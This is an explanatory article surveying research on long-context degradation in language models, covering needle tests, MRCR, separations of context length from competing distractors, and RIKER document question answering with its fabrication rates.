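Chroma criticises NoLiMa because 72.4% of its pairs require outside knowledge, such as the location of a museum, so the test measures knowledge as well as search. Missing knowledge may explain a low score at every length. It explains GPT-4o's decline as the text grows less well, because GPT-4o could use nearly all of that knowledge when the text was short.

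A model can also give the correct name by guessing. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to guard against this by requiring the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer. The inputs are up to a million characters long.

### Near misses, shuffled text and old conversations

One of Chroma's questions asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The needle contained the answer, which was to write every week. Chroma then added distractors about the best advice from a professor, the worst advice from the classmate, the best advice from a high school classmate, and advice the narrator no longer considered the best. One distractor lowered accuracy and all four lowered it further, and the drops were larger in longer inputs. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others.

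When Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 failed, they tended to respond that they could not find an answer, which in the Halden example would be a false "not found". The GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer, which would be "90 days" in that example.

The 18 models did better on average when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which kept the topic and length the same but destroyed the argument. This is surprising because one might expect a needle to stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the flow. Chroma offers no firm explanation. Choosing a needle on the same topic as the text had a less consistent effect. It made the task harder in Graham's essays but hardly mattered in the research papers.

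For a more realistic test, Chroma used 306 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval collection. Each model answered once with the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the relevant parts alone. Reasoning before answering improved both scores, but scores with the full history remained lower.

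The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they abstained. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the history did not give the dates, although it did and the correct answer was six days. The comparison somewhat favors the short version, because a person had already found the relevant parts of the history. It is still close to the choice a developer faces between sending a model everything and sending it a selection.

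In Chroma's last test, the model had to copy a text that repeated one word, such as "apple", up to 10,000 times, with a single "apples" somewhere among them. All the models became less accurate as the text grew, and some began to produce words that were not in the input. After about 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B started writing about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach. The test does not isolate the effect of input length, because a longer input also requires a longer output, and each additional word is another chance for a mistake.

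### Small losses on easy questions

Some tests found almost no loss. Ponnusamy, Chandran and Hossain (2026), in *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation*, asked three open-weight models 200 general-knowledge questions, first alone and then after 15,000 words (roughly 20,000 tokens) of irrelevant text. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98% for Llama 3.1 70B, from 99% to 97.5% for Qwen1.5-14B, and from 99.5% to 98.5% for Mixtral 8x7B. Each model made only one to three more mistakes with the added text, few enough that chance could explain them. Qwen also missed one question without added text that it answered correctly at every longer length.

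Facts were also hidden at the start, middle and end of the text, and Llama and Qwen retrieved them at every length in the two larger-scale tests. The extra text mainly slowed the models down. Llama's average response time was about eight times as long with 15,000 extra words as without them.

These results are compatible with NoLiMa's. The 200 questions were easy, and the models could answer them from training without finding evidence in the context. The test shows that irrelevant text need not interfere with recall of facts learned in training, whereas NoLiMa measures how often a model fails when it needs one particular sentence from the context and the question does not repeat that sentence's words.

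### Eight identical requests in a million tokens

As scores on the basic needle test approached 100%, developers began to report results on harder tests. The most common is MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), which Kiran Vodrahalli of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed in 2024. Laboratories now use the version that OpenAI published. The model receives a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for the same thing, such as a poem about a certain topic, and gets a different response each time. The model must then reproduce a specified response, for example the fourth. Because the requests are alike, it has to keep track of their order.

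The hardest variant has eight identical requests. The score is the average similarity between the model's reply and the requested text across all conversations, so a partly correct copy earns partial credit. A model that reproduced one of the eight texts at random would score at least 12.5%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for two ranges of input length. Anthropic tested its own models and took the results for other models from Context Arena, an independent site.

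| Model | 128K to 256K tokens | 524K to 1,024K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.9% | no score |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | 24.5% |

Opus 4.6 and both Gemini models lost accuracy as the conversations got longer, but by very different amounts. Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on the longer conversations, though both of its scores are so close to random choice that the difference means little. Other small differences call for caution too, because OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-5.2 in the shorter range, six points more than Context Arena did.

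Anthropic presented the 1M result at the launch of Opus 4.6 as progress against context rot, and others repeated it. The AI Central newsletter *The million token models* contrasts Opus 4.6's 78.3% with 26.3% for Gemini "on the same test", which it wrongly describes as Anthropic's benchmark. The 78.3% comes from the system card, where Opus 4.6 could use 64,000 tokens for reasoning. At the highest effort setting, it scored 76.0%. R&D World traces the 26.3% to Google's November 2025 evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, although the newsletter lists the later Gemini 3.1 Pro among its models.

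Both developers used eight requests, but the input lengths probably differed. R&D World describes Google's 26.3% as the score at the million-token mark, whereas Anthropic's figure covers inputs from about half a million tokens upward. If so, Google's test was harder on average. The gap is still real, because Context Arena measured 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in the range Anthropic used. The ratio of about three to one is specific to these two models, their settings and this task.

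Newer models have not always done better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% in the shorter range and 32.2% in the longer one, according to the technology site All Things How, which cites the model's system card. Its score at a million tokens was less than half of Opus 4.6's, although it improved at programming. At the same length, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.9%, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, a blog post that attributes its figures to Anthropic. The leading models of November 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, are all newer than these, but the drop from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is a good reason not to assume that they score higher.

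GraphWalks, another test from OpenAI, fills the context with a network of points, each named with a random code, and one-way links between them. The model must list either all the points that link directly to a given point, called its parents, or all the points a certain number of steps away from it. Its score falls if it omits correct points or includes wrong ones. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 scored 95.1% on parents with about 256,000 tokens and 71.1% on the full set, in which half the problems have about a million tokens. On questions about points a certain number of steps away, it scored 61.5% and 41.2% respectively.

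Anthropic found two problems with GraphWalks. The suggested scoring formula gave no credit when the correct answer was an empty list and the model also returned an empty list, and the instructions did not make clear whether answers should include points along the way. Anthropic corrected both, so its scores may not be comparable with those of laboratories that used the original version.

### More text is also different text

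In GraphWalks, a longer context contains a larger network, so the task becomes harder as well as longer. RULER's word lists have the same problem, because longer lists contain more uncommon words that the model must distinguish from the common ones. A drop in these scores therefore combines the effects of length and difficulty.

Chroma argues that needle tests isolate the effect of input length because they keep the task the same. But its shuffling experiment is evidence against this. The shuffled and unshuffled texts contained the same sentences and were equally long, yet the models performed differently on them. If the order of irrelevant sentences affects performance, their subject, style and chance resemblance to the question may affect it too, and all of these change whenever a tester adds another essay.

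Chroma's report also describes a test called Latent List, whose results support the same conclusion. A model must work out the result of a fixed number of operations on a Python list as the tester adds irrelevant code. Extra operations that cancelled each other out hurt performance more than commands that only print something. A model can ignore a print command, but it has to follow the cancelling operations to discover that they make no difference.

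Liu and colleagues likewise changed length, distractors and distance together when they increased the number of passages from 10 to 30. The title of a 2025 paper states that *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, but testing that claim requires an experiment that changes the length without adding anything a model could mistake for the evidence.

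## Tests that separate length from competing text

Two studies have tried to separate the effect of length from that of the added text, and reached different conclusions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, which Yufeng Du and colleagues published in October 2025, reports large losses in accuracy even when the filler is blank space or the model cannot attend to it. In November 2026, Yinuo Liu replied that length barely reduces accuracy when a model only has to look something up, and that contradictory statements cause most of the loss. Du and colleagues' results favor shortening the context, while Liu's favor removing documents that contradict the current ones, such as old drafts, and leaving irrelevant ones in.

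### Essays, blank space and hidden tokens

Du and colleagues split each test problem into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the very start of the context, where models usually find it easily, and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. In the simplest of their four tasks, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the model has to add three of them. The other three are school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming problems (HumanEval), all taken from well-known test sets. Most experiments used two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

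Du and colleagues checked whether the models could find the evidence by asking them, in a separate run, to recite it along with the question. They counted only exact matches. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama recited 97% of the exam questions correctly, the same share as with no filler, but its accuracy on them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Mistral recited 99% of the variable problems correctly, but its share of correct sums fell from 68% to 2%. On the exam questions, however, Mistral's recitation rate fell by 28.9 points, more than its accuracy did, so a failure to find the evidence could account for the lost accuracy.

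Du and colleagues then tried filler that should distract less. They replaced the essays with blank space, first between the evidence and the question, then before the evidence, so that the evidence stayed next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler so that its tokens received no attention. The model then read only the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but the masked tokens still counted in the position numbering, so the evidence was still up to 30,000 positions away from the question. The table gives the percentage points lost at 30,000 tokens of each filler.

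| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Blank space after evidence | Blank space before evidence | Hidden filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 87.8% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, exam questions | 63.2% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, programming | 57.3% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0% | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
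| Mistral, arithmetic | 70.6% | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| Mistral, exam questions | 54.1% | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.8% | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Differences of a few points between columns mean little, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once and even the scores without filler varied. Without filler, Mistral got 70.6% of the arithmetic problems right in one set of runs and 64.2% in another. Each loss in the table is relative to the score without filler in the same set.

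Essays lowered accuracy more than blank space in every row, so what fills the context clearly matters. The distance between the evidence and the question also matters, at least for some tasks. Moving the blank space in front of the evidence reduced Llama's loss on sums from 48 points to 20 and Mistral's loss on arithmetic from 30 to 7.9, as the training-distance explanation predicts. But Llama's loss on exam questions barely changed. It still lost 19 points, even though the evidence was next to the question and nothing else in the context resembled the evidence.

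In one such failure, the context stated that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly worked out that x2 was 100. Three steps later, its output stated that it did not have the value of x2, and it gave no value for x3.

Exact recitation is a strict check, but it does not prove that the model found the evidence when it solved the problem. The model recited and solved in separate runs, and it may have located the text only when told to copy it. Copying a list from the top also takes less searching than picking out three entries, because each copied entry leads to the next. To compute a sum, the model must find three variables among 47 others in the same format.

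When Mistral first recited the evidence and then solved the problem in a new context containing only the recitation, its accuracy on arithmetic with 26,250 tokens of essays rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points from the same method on document questions from RULER. The method is useful to developers, but it doesn't show whether length or competing text causes the loss in accuracy, because the new context removes both.

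Large commercial models lost much less accuracy, though Du and colleagues tested them only with blank space as filler. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the variables perfectly. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on arithmetic and 1.0 on exam questions, while Gemini gained 6.2 on arithmetic and lost 3.9 on exam questions. The results for a Claude model, labelled 3.5 in one place and 3.7 in another, are hard to trust. Its figures for sums and programming are identical, probably by mistake. Its score on exam questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below what guessing would score, so many of its replies may not have named an option in the expected form.

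### The same filler, left visible

Liu tested five open-weight models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on a simpler task. Each context contained filler and a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." It ended with a question about that code, followed by the words "The secret code of the river is". Liu changed only the filler and kept the context length and the position of the sentence with the code fixed. The filler was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing (sentences with the same wording but different codes). In a third version, Liu masked the filler as Du and colleagues had done.

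Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code at least 96% of the time at every length up to 32,000 tokens. Three other models scored 97% or more in tests up to about 4,000 tokens, and the fifth, OLMo 2 1B, scored 91% at 2,048. With competing filler of the same length, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

When the filler was hidden, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell as the gap grew, from 93% at 8,000 tokens to 73% at 24,000 and 52% at 32,000. With the same filler visible, accuracy at 32,000 tokens was 46 points higher. Liu also measured the probability the model assigned to the correct code. Compared with the short context, the median fell by 0.4% with 32,000 tokens of visible random numbers, by 70% with the numbers hidden, and by more than 99% with competing sentences.

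The model did far worse with the filler masked than with it visible. If masking only removed a distraction, it would not lower performance, so Liu concludes that masking does harm of its own and is not a fair test of length. Distance alone can't explain the difference, because the evidence was equally far from the question in both versions. Models never meet tens of thousands of consecutive empty positions in training, so the drop may reflect how badly the model handles an unfamiliar gap that no real document contains. The harm varies between models and was much smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

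Du and colleagues' results show a hint of the same problem. Llama lost more accuracy with hidden filler than with visible blank space on all four tasks, though only slightly on two. On arithmetic, it even lost more with hidden filler than with visible essays.

Liu accepts that the original loss occurs but disputes its cause. In a repeat of the masking experiment on 1,000 exam questions, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 hidden tokens.

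### Contradictions do most of the harm

Liu's competing filler combines ordinary distractors with rival statements, so the fall to between 11% and 21% may not be due to ordinary distractors alone. Each filler sentence gives a code for one of 51 nouns, so about one in 51 gives a different code for the river. On average, there were 3.2 of these rival statements in a context of 2,048 tokens and 50.5 in a context of 32,768.

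Liu could separate the effects in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens. Without a rival, the five models scored 97% to 100%, even with near-copies about other nouns surrounding the evidence. With at least one rival, they scored 25% to 52%, and adding more rivals at the same length lowered scores further. Liu also inserted up to five extra sentences about other nouns, and their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the loss. Near-copies may do more harm in longer contexts, but Liu could not measure this because every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contained a rival.

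As with the copied codes in the test by Ghaffari and colleagues, nothing in the text identifies the correct code for the river. Even a perfect reader would have to guess, and would be right half the time with one rival, about 7% of the time with 13 rivals (roughly the average at 8,000 tokens) and 2% of the time with 50. Qwen2.5-1.5B's 11% to 21% is no worse than such guessing, so it is weak evidence that the model could not find a sentence. In a real folder, a date or a signature would usually distinguish the Halden contract from its draft, and a test of competition should include such a clue.

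Liu's practical advice still holds despite this objection. A model that receives 50 conflicting codes will probably give a wrong one, and removing the conflicts beforehand will help more than removing random numbers.

### Attention mass as a predictor

If competing text does harm by drawing attention away from the evidence, the amount of attention the evidence gets should predict when the model fails. For each model and setting, Liu picked the eight attention heads that gave the evidence the most attention in the short context, then measured the average share of attention they gave it from the last token before the answer. This share, called the attention mass, was between 0.51 and 0.77 in short contexts, depending on the model, and between 0.17 and 0.31 with competing filler.

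Liu then compared how well the logarithms of attention mass and context length predicted the loss. The loss is the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of the correct code fell. The table covers 126,473 trials with contexts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. The last column is converted from Liu's fitted slopes.

| Model | Variation explained by attention mass | Variation explained by length | Probability of correct code that remains when attention mass halves |
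|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35% | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58% | 5% | 21% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 41% | 7% | 31% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 2% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 8% | 15% |

If the probability of the correct code were proportional to attention mass, every figure in the last column would be 50%. The actual losses are steeper, so a single head's share of attention does not fully explain them. Differences between the models in this column mean little, because some split a four-digit code into more tokens than others.

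The averages also obscure a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss rose steeply only once the attention mass fell below about 0.35. The model could give the evidence about half as much attention as it did in a short context and still answer correctly. The threshold differs in other models. A model with such a threshold could look robust as distractors accumulate and then fail after only a few more.

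All of this evidence is correlational. Liu measured attention and loss together but did not change one to see its effect on the other. When two sentences give different codes for the river, even a good reader would divide its attention between them and be unsure of the answer, so the contradiction could cause both the divided attention and the higher loss. An experimenter could test the causal claim by artificially reducing attention on the evidence, without changing the text, and checking whether the answer changes.

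These trials also favored attention mass over length, because length varied only by a factor of four while the number of rivals ranged from none to more than six, and a factor that varies little cannot explain much. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention mass did explain more of the variation than length, at 32% against 2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% against 3% in Llama 3.2 3B. But in SmolLM2, in contexts of up to 8,000 tokens, length explained 18%. Among contexts without a rival, attention mass explained only 2% to 10%, so it accounts for little of the loss that contradictions did not cause.

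### Other comparisons at equal length

Three further studies from 2026 kept the number of passages the same and varied how closely they resembled the evidence. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, May 2026) gave two small models a question and 20 short passages, one of which contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the best matches from a keyword search. In the easier version, poor matches replaced 15 of the 19. Both versions were about 1,500 tokens long.

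| Passages in the context | Phi-2, exact answers | Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one with the answer | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| With 19 strong distractors | 24.5% | 22.0% |
| With 4 strong and 15 weak distractors | 30.5% | 26.5% |

Replacing most of the strong distractors recovered 21% of Phi-2's loss and 15% of Qwen's, though Qwen's gain could be due to chance. When passages were 80 words long instead of 50, the same replacement didn't increase Qwen's exact answers. These results don't show that length caused the rest of the loss, because four strong distractors were still present, and the first few take the most attention in the softmax formula. Strict scoring may also exaggerate the loss. With all 19 strong distractors, Phi-2's output contained the correct answer 70% of the time but matched it exactly only 24.5% of the time.

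In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (November 2026), Gupta, Liu and Zou tested larger models on a task close to the Halden example. The model had to extract a clause from a passage of about 100 words in a commercial contract, and that passage was surrounded by passages from other contracts. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how many words the reply shares with the correct clause.

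| Passages in the context | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct one | 68.5 | 78.0 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| With 4 random others | 61.1 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 72.9 |
| With 4 similar others | 50.1 | 64.4 | 67.5 | 69.9 |
| With 49 random others | 40.8 | 53.6 | 45.7 | 49.7 |
| With 49 similar others | 29.1 | 40.5 | 37.4 | 41.7 |

If the other passages were about as long as the correct one, all 50 together contained only about 5,000 words, a tiny fraction of these models' context windows. Yet GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, lost more than 35 points when the other 49 passages were similar. In every model, similar passages lowered scores more than the same number of random ones. Four similar passages lowered GPT-5's score about as much as 19 random ones, which left it at 49.5.

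The number of random passages had an even larger effect, but this does not show an effect of length, because random passages from other contracts are still contract language and some may contain a clause of the type requested. Gupta and colleagues removed known answers to the same type of question from the similar passages, but they don't describe doing the same for the random ones. Their study did not test neutral filler.

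Similarity mattered much less when Gupta and colleagues asked questions about scientific papers. When they added six whole papers on dissimilar topics, GPT-5 lost 12.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 15.2. Each model lost only about 4 points more when the added papers were on similar topics. All the papers concern language processing, so even the dissimilar ones share much of their vocabulary with the question.

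Gupta and colleagues also tested five open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on puzzles, and the results suggest that the harm from similar distractors depends on the task. In one puzzle, the model had to infer a rule from examples, and distractors that suggested a different rule lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 21.0%. In another, the names in the question identified the right passage, and similar distractors did no harm. Mixing the steps of several arithmetic problems together also lowered accuracy, from 89.5% to 55.1%, although the statements were the same.

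In October 2026, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues reported a similar comparison in *UNREAL*, using NoLiMa, the needle test in which the question and evidence share few words. With the evidence always present, distractors selected by a search lowered the score more than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as the number of distractors grew.

### Looking up a fact and reasoning from it

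The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they tested different abilities. Liu's models had to complete a sentence whose earlier words appear unchanged in the evidence, so the task resembles the basic needle test, on which Hsieh and colleagues also found nearly perfect scores. NoLiMa shows how much the matching words matter, since GPT-4o lost about 30 points at 32,000 tokens without them. Liu's result shows that length does little harm to accuracy when the question repeats the evidence's wording. That result covers 32,000 tokens for one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and much shorter contexts for the others.

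Liu also dismisses the evidence of Du and colleagues too quickly, treating the experiment with hidden tokens as the only remaining evidence for a pure effect of length. With visible essays unrelated to the exam questions, Llama lost 24 points and Mistral 20. The essays contain no rival answers, so contradictions cannot explain these losses. They may not be perfectly neutral, however, since Chroma found that shuffling the sentences of essays changes the results.

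A smaller experiment by Liu on exam questions compares all the fillers in one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 4,096 tokens:

| Filler | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, hidden | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

Neutral text lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and blank space lowered it by 23.1, so blank space is a poor substitute for harmless text, at least in this model. The larger drop may occur because long runs of spaces are unusual input. However, blank space did not cause this drop at 2,048 tokens, and it harmed Du and colleagues' models less than essays did, so its strangeness cannot explain all of their results. Liu did not test visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens on exam questions, and accepts that length may harm reasoning.

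In large models, competing text seems to reduce accuracy more than length does. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 7 points from 30,000 tokens of blank space, and Ponnusamy and colleagues found drops of 1.5 points or less from about 20,000 tokens of irrelevant text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost far more from a few thousand words of similar contract clauses. However, these tests used different models and tasks, and some of the questions asked with irrelevant text needed no evidence from the context.

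### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive test would vary length and the number of distractors separately, using the same large models and questions. In Liu's competing contexts, the number of distractors grew with length, and in Gupta and colleagues' contract test, each added passage was also a distractor. Neither study compared five distractors in 8,000 tokens with the same five in 500,000, with neutral text filling the rest of the longer context.

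Each piece of evidence would need two questions. "What is the notice period in the Halden contract?" tests retrieval. "What is the last day to give notice if the contract is to end on 31 December?" also requires a calculation, and the correct answer is 1 November. The model should quote the clause in the same reply, so that the tester can see whether it found the evidence even if its answer is wrong. Competing statements should carry a date or label that shows which one is valid. Most of the neutral text should come before the evidence, so that the distance between the evidence and the question stays the same. The neutral text should also come from several sources, in case one of them unexpectedly lowers accuracy.

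| Change to the context | If length alone does the harm | If competition does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text only, 8,000 to 500,000 tokens | Accuracy falls | No change |
| Five distractors, 8,000 to 500,000 tokens | Accuracy falls | No change |
| 500,000 tokens, five to 500 distractors | No change | Accuracy falls |

With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of about 90%, each score would have a margin of error of about two points, small enough to detect the losses that matter in practice. If accuracy in the first row fell for the notice date but not for the notice period, Liu would be right about retrieval and Du and colleagues about reasoning. An experimenter who ran the same test on a large open-weight model could also directly change the attention on the evidence.

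## Document question answering: gradual decline, sudden collapse and invented answers

Asking a model about business documents that fill its context is a more realistic test than asking it for the secret code of a river. Some of the questions are about things the documents don't contain. JV Roig of Kamiwaza, a company that sells AI software to businesses, ran such a test for *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026). Roig gave 35 open-weight models questions about leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, and processed 172 billion tokens in total. Most of the models lost accuracy gradually as the documents accumulated, but one model's accuracy collapsed. Many also stated rents for leases that did not exist.

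### Answers first, documents second

Testers usually start from existing documents and have people write questions and answers about them. Roig's method, RIKER, starts from the answers. A program fills a database with invented people, rents and dates, then uses templates to turn the entries into documents. Because the program already has the correct answers, it can score replies without a human or a second model as judge. It can also generate new documents at any time, so no model can have seen them in training.

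All the documents come from the same database, so they agree with each other. If an agent closes a lease, the sales report on that lease names the same agent. The documents contain none of the rival statements that caused most of the harm in Liu's experiments, so contradictions cannot explain the losses.

Some questions need only one document ("What is the monthly rent?"), and accuracy on these is the grounding score. Aggregation questions, such as how many leases a landlord has, require information from several documents. Probe questions ask about people who do not appear in the documents, or about details that a document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct answer to these is "Unknown" or "N/A".

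Roig's fabrication rate is the share of probes that a model gets wrong, so it includes replies that copy a real rent from someone else's lease and, presumably, unreadable replies.

The first RIKER paper, Roig's *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), used 110 documents for the 32K context, 369 for 128K and 637 for 200K. The later study, from March 2026, added questions and settings. All 35 models took the 32K test, but only 26 had context windows large enough for the 128K test and 11 for the 200K test. Each model answered every question eight times at each of four settings, and Roig reports the results from the best setting at each length. Users who don't know the best setting can expect slightly lower scores, typically by up to 2 points at 32K.

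### Gradual losses and a collapse

From 32K to 128K, the median loss in accuracy across the 26 models was 10.4 percentage points. GLM 4.7 lost only 3.2 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Llama 3.2 1B gained 3.8 points, but it was so inaccurate at both lengths that the gain means little.

The 11 models that went on to 200K lost 23.9 points on average from their 32K scores. Roig points out that this is more than double the earlier median, but this compares a mean with a median from a different set of models. The 11 models lost 11.8 of those points by 128K and the other 12.1 by 200K. More than half of the second loss comes from GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The other nine lost an average of 13.2 points by 128K and another 6.6 by 200K. Their rate of loss fell from about 1.4 points per 10,000 tokens to 0.9.

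| Model | Accuracy at 32K | 128K | 200K | Fabrication at 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 90.2% | 79.9% | 69.9% | 20.2% | 22.1% | 35.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% | 17.6% | 10.5% | 46.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 71.6% |

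Qwen3 Next lost about 6 points up to 128K and about 5 more after that. Llama 4 Maverick lost 23 points, nearly all of them before 128K. GLM 4.6 ranked sixth of 35 models at 32K but last of 11 at 200K, where it scored lower than the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B had at 32K. If the test had stopped at 128K, GLM 4.7 would have appeared to be the most robust model.

These differences are too large to come from the choice of documents. In the first paper, Roig generated four sets of documents at 128K and tested four models on each. The two best models varied by 1.5 points between sets and the weakest by 6.1.

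But these results do not isolate the effect of length. A longer RIKER context contains more leases with the same layout, so distractors increase along with tokens, as they did in Gupta and colleagues' contract test. RIKER still shows what a company can expect when it adds more of its files to the context, whether the cause is length, distractors or both.

### Finding what is there and admitting what is not

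With a 32K-token context, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally good at finding facts, with best grounding scores of 91.5% and 90.2%. Yet GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3.4% of the probes at its best setting, and Llama 3.1 70B to 49.5%.

The two scores can differ this much because a model that always answered from the closest match would do well on grounding but fabricate an answer on every probe. To do well on both, a model must also detect when the closest match isn't close enough. The attention formula doesn't check for this. Its weights add up to 1 even when nothing matches, so a model asked about a tenant who doesn't exist still draws on another tenant's lease.

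Roig suggests that developers train this resistance to fabrication separately, because a model's family seemed to predict it better than its size. The evidence is mixed. Size did predict fabrication poorly among the Llama 3.1 models. The 8-billion-parameter model fabricated answers on 40% of probes, the 70-billion model on 50% and the 405-billion model on 27%. But family also predicted it poorly among the Qwen models, whose rates ranged from 7% to 57%.

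*Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026), a follow-up from June 2026, offers a cleaner comparison because it tested the same model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, with reasoning switched on and off. At 32K, switching reasoning off lowered the model's grounding score, which measures how well it finds facts, only from 94.6% to 92.5%. Its error rate on the probes rose from 2.0% to 69.9%.

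Reasoning does not always help. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B had the highest grounding score of any model at 32K (99.7%), but it also got 28% of the probes wrong, about twice its rate without reasoning.

Up to 128K tokens, the choice of model affects fabrication far more than context length does. With each model at its best setting, fabrication rates ranged from 1% to 78% at 32K, while the median increase from 32K to 128K was under 4 percentage points. Roig calls context length the strongest driver of increased fabrication, which is true for GLM 4.6 but overstates the effect on most models up to 128K.

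Seven of the 26 models fabricated less at 128K than at 32K. Roig discusses three of them and notes that they performed poorly overall. GLM 4.7, another of the seven, did not perform poorly, and its lowest fabrication rate fell from 16% at 32K to 10% at 128K.

Some of these improvements may be noise. In the first paper, Qwen3 Next's fabrication rate fell from 40.9% at 32K to 9.6% at 128K, but Roig suspected that the 32K test had too few probes, about 11. With more probes in March, the rates were 7.0% at 32K and 8.0% at 128K.

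All 11 models fabricated answers more often at 200K tokens than at 32K, with a median increase of almost 10 percentage points, and none had a fabrication rate below 10% at 200K. One possible reason is that more documents contain more passages that nearly match the question. When the answer is missing, there is no correct passage for the model to choose over the closest match.

### Why totals go wrong first

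Aggregation scores fell fastest. Between 32K and 200K tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B lost 32 points on aggregation and 11 on single-document questions. In Lewis's tables, the 54 model configurations tested at both lengths lost an average of about 22 points on aggregation, 10 on single-document questions and 7 on probes.

Accuracy falls partly because the questions get harder. The first RIKER paper used 10 leases at 32K and 60 at 200K. To give the total monthly rent of all leases, a model needs ten rents in the short context and sixty in the long one. If it reads each rent correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it has all ten right 90% of the time but all sixty only 55% of the time, even though it reads each lease equally well in both contexts. The same multiplication can make a smooth decline look like a sudden collapse.

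The calculation explains only part of the loss, because not every aggregation question covers every lease and the models may also read each lease less accurately in a longer context. It still supports one of Roig's suggestions, to break an aggregation question into separate lookups, one per document.

Aggregation questions also cause some models to repeat themselves until they reach the output limit. In the first paper, this was rare on the other kinds of question.

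How often it happens depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks its next token. (The temperature in the attention formula is a separate number.) At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks a less probable one. The table gives the percentage of replies that reached the output limit in the March study.

| Model and context | Temperature 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
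|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200K | 4.80 | 4.21 | 3.00 | 1.82 |
| GLM 4.6, 200K | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7, 200K | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

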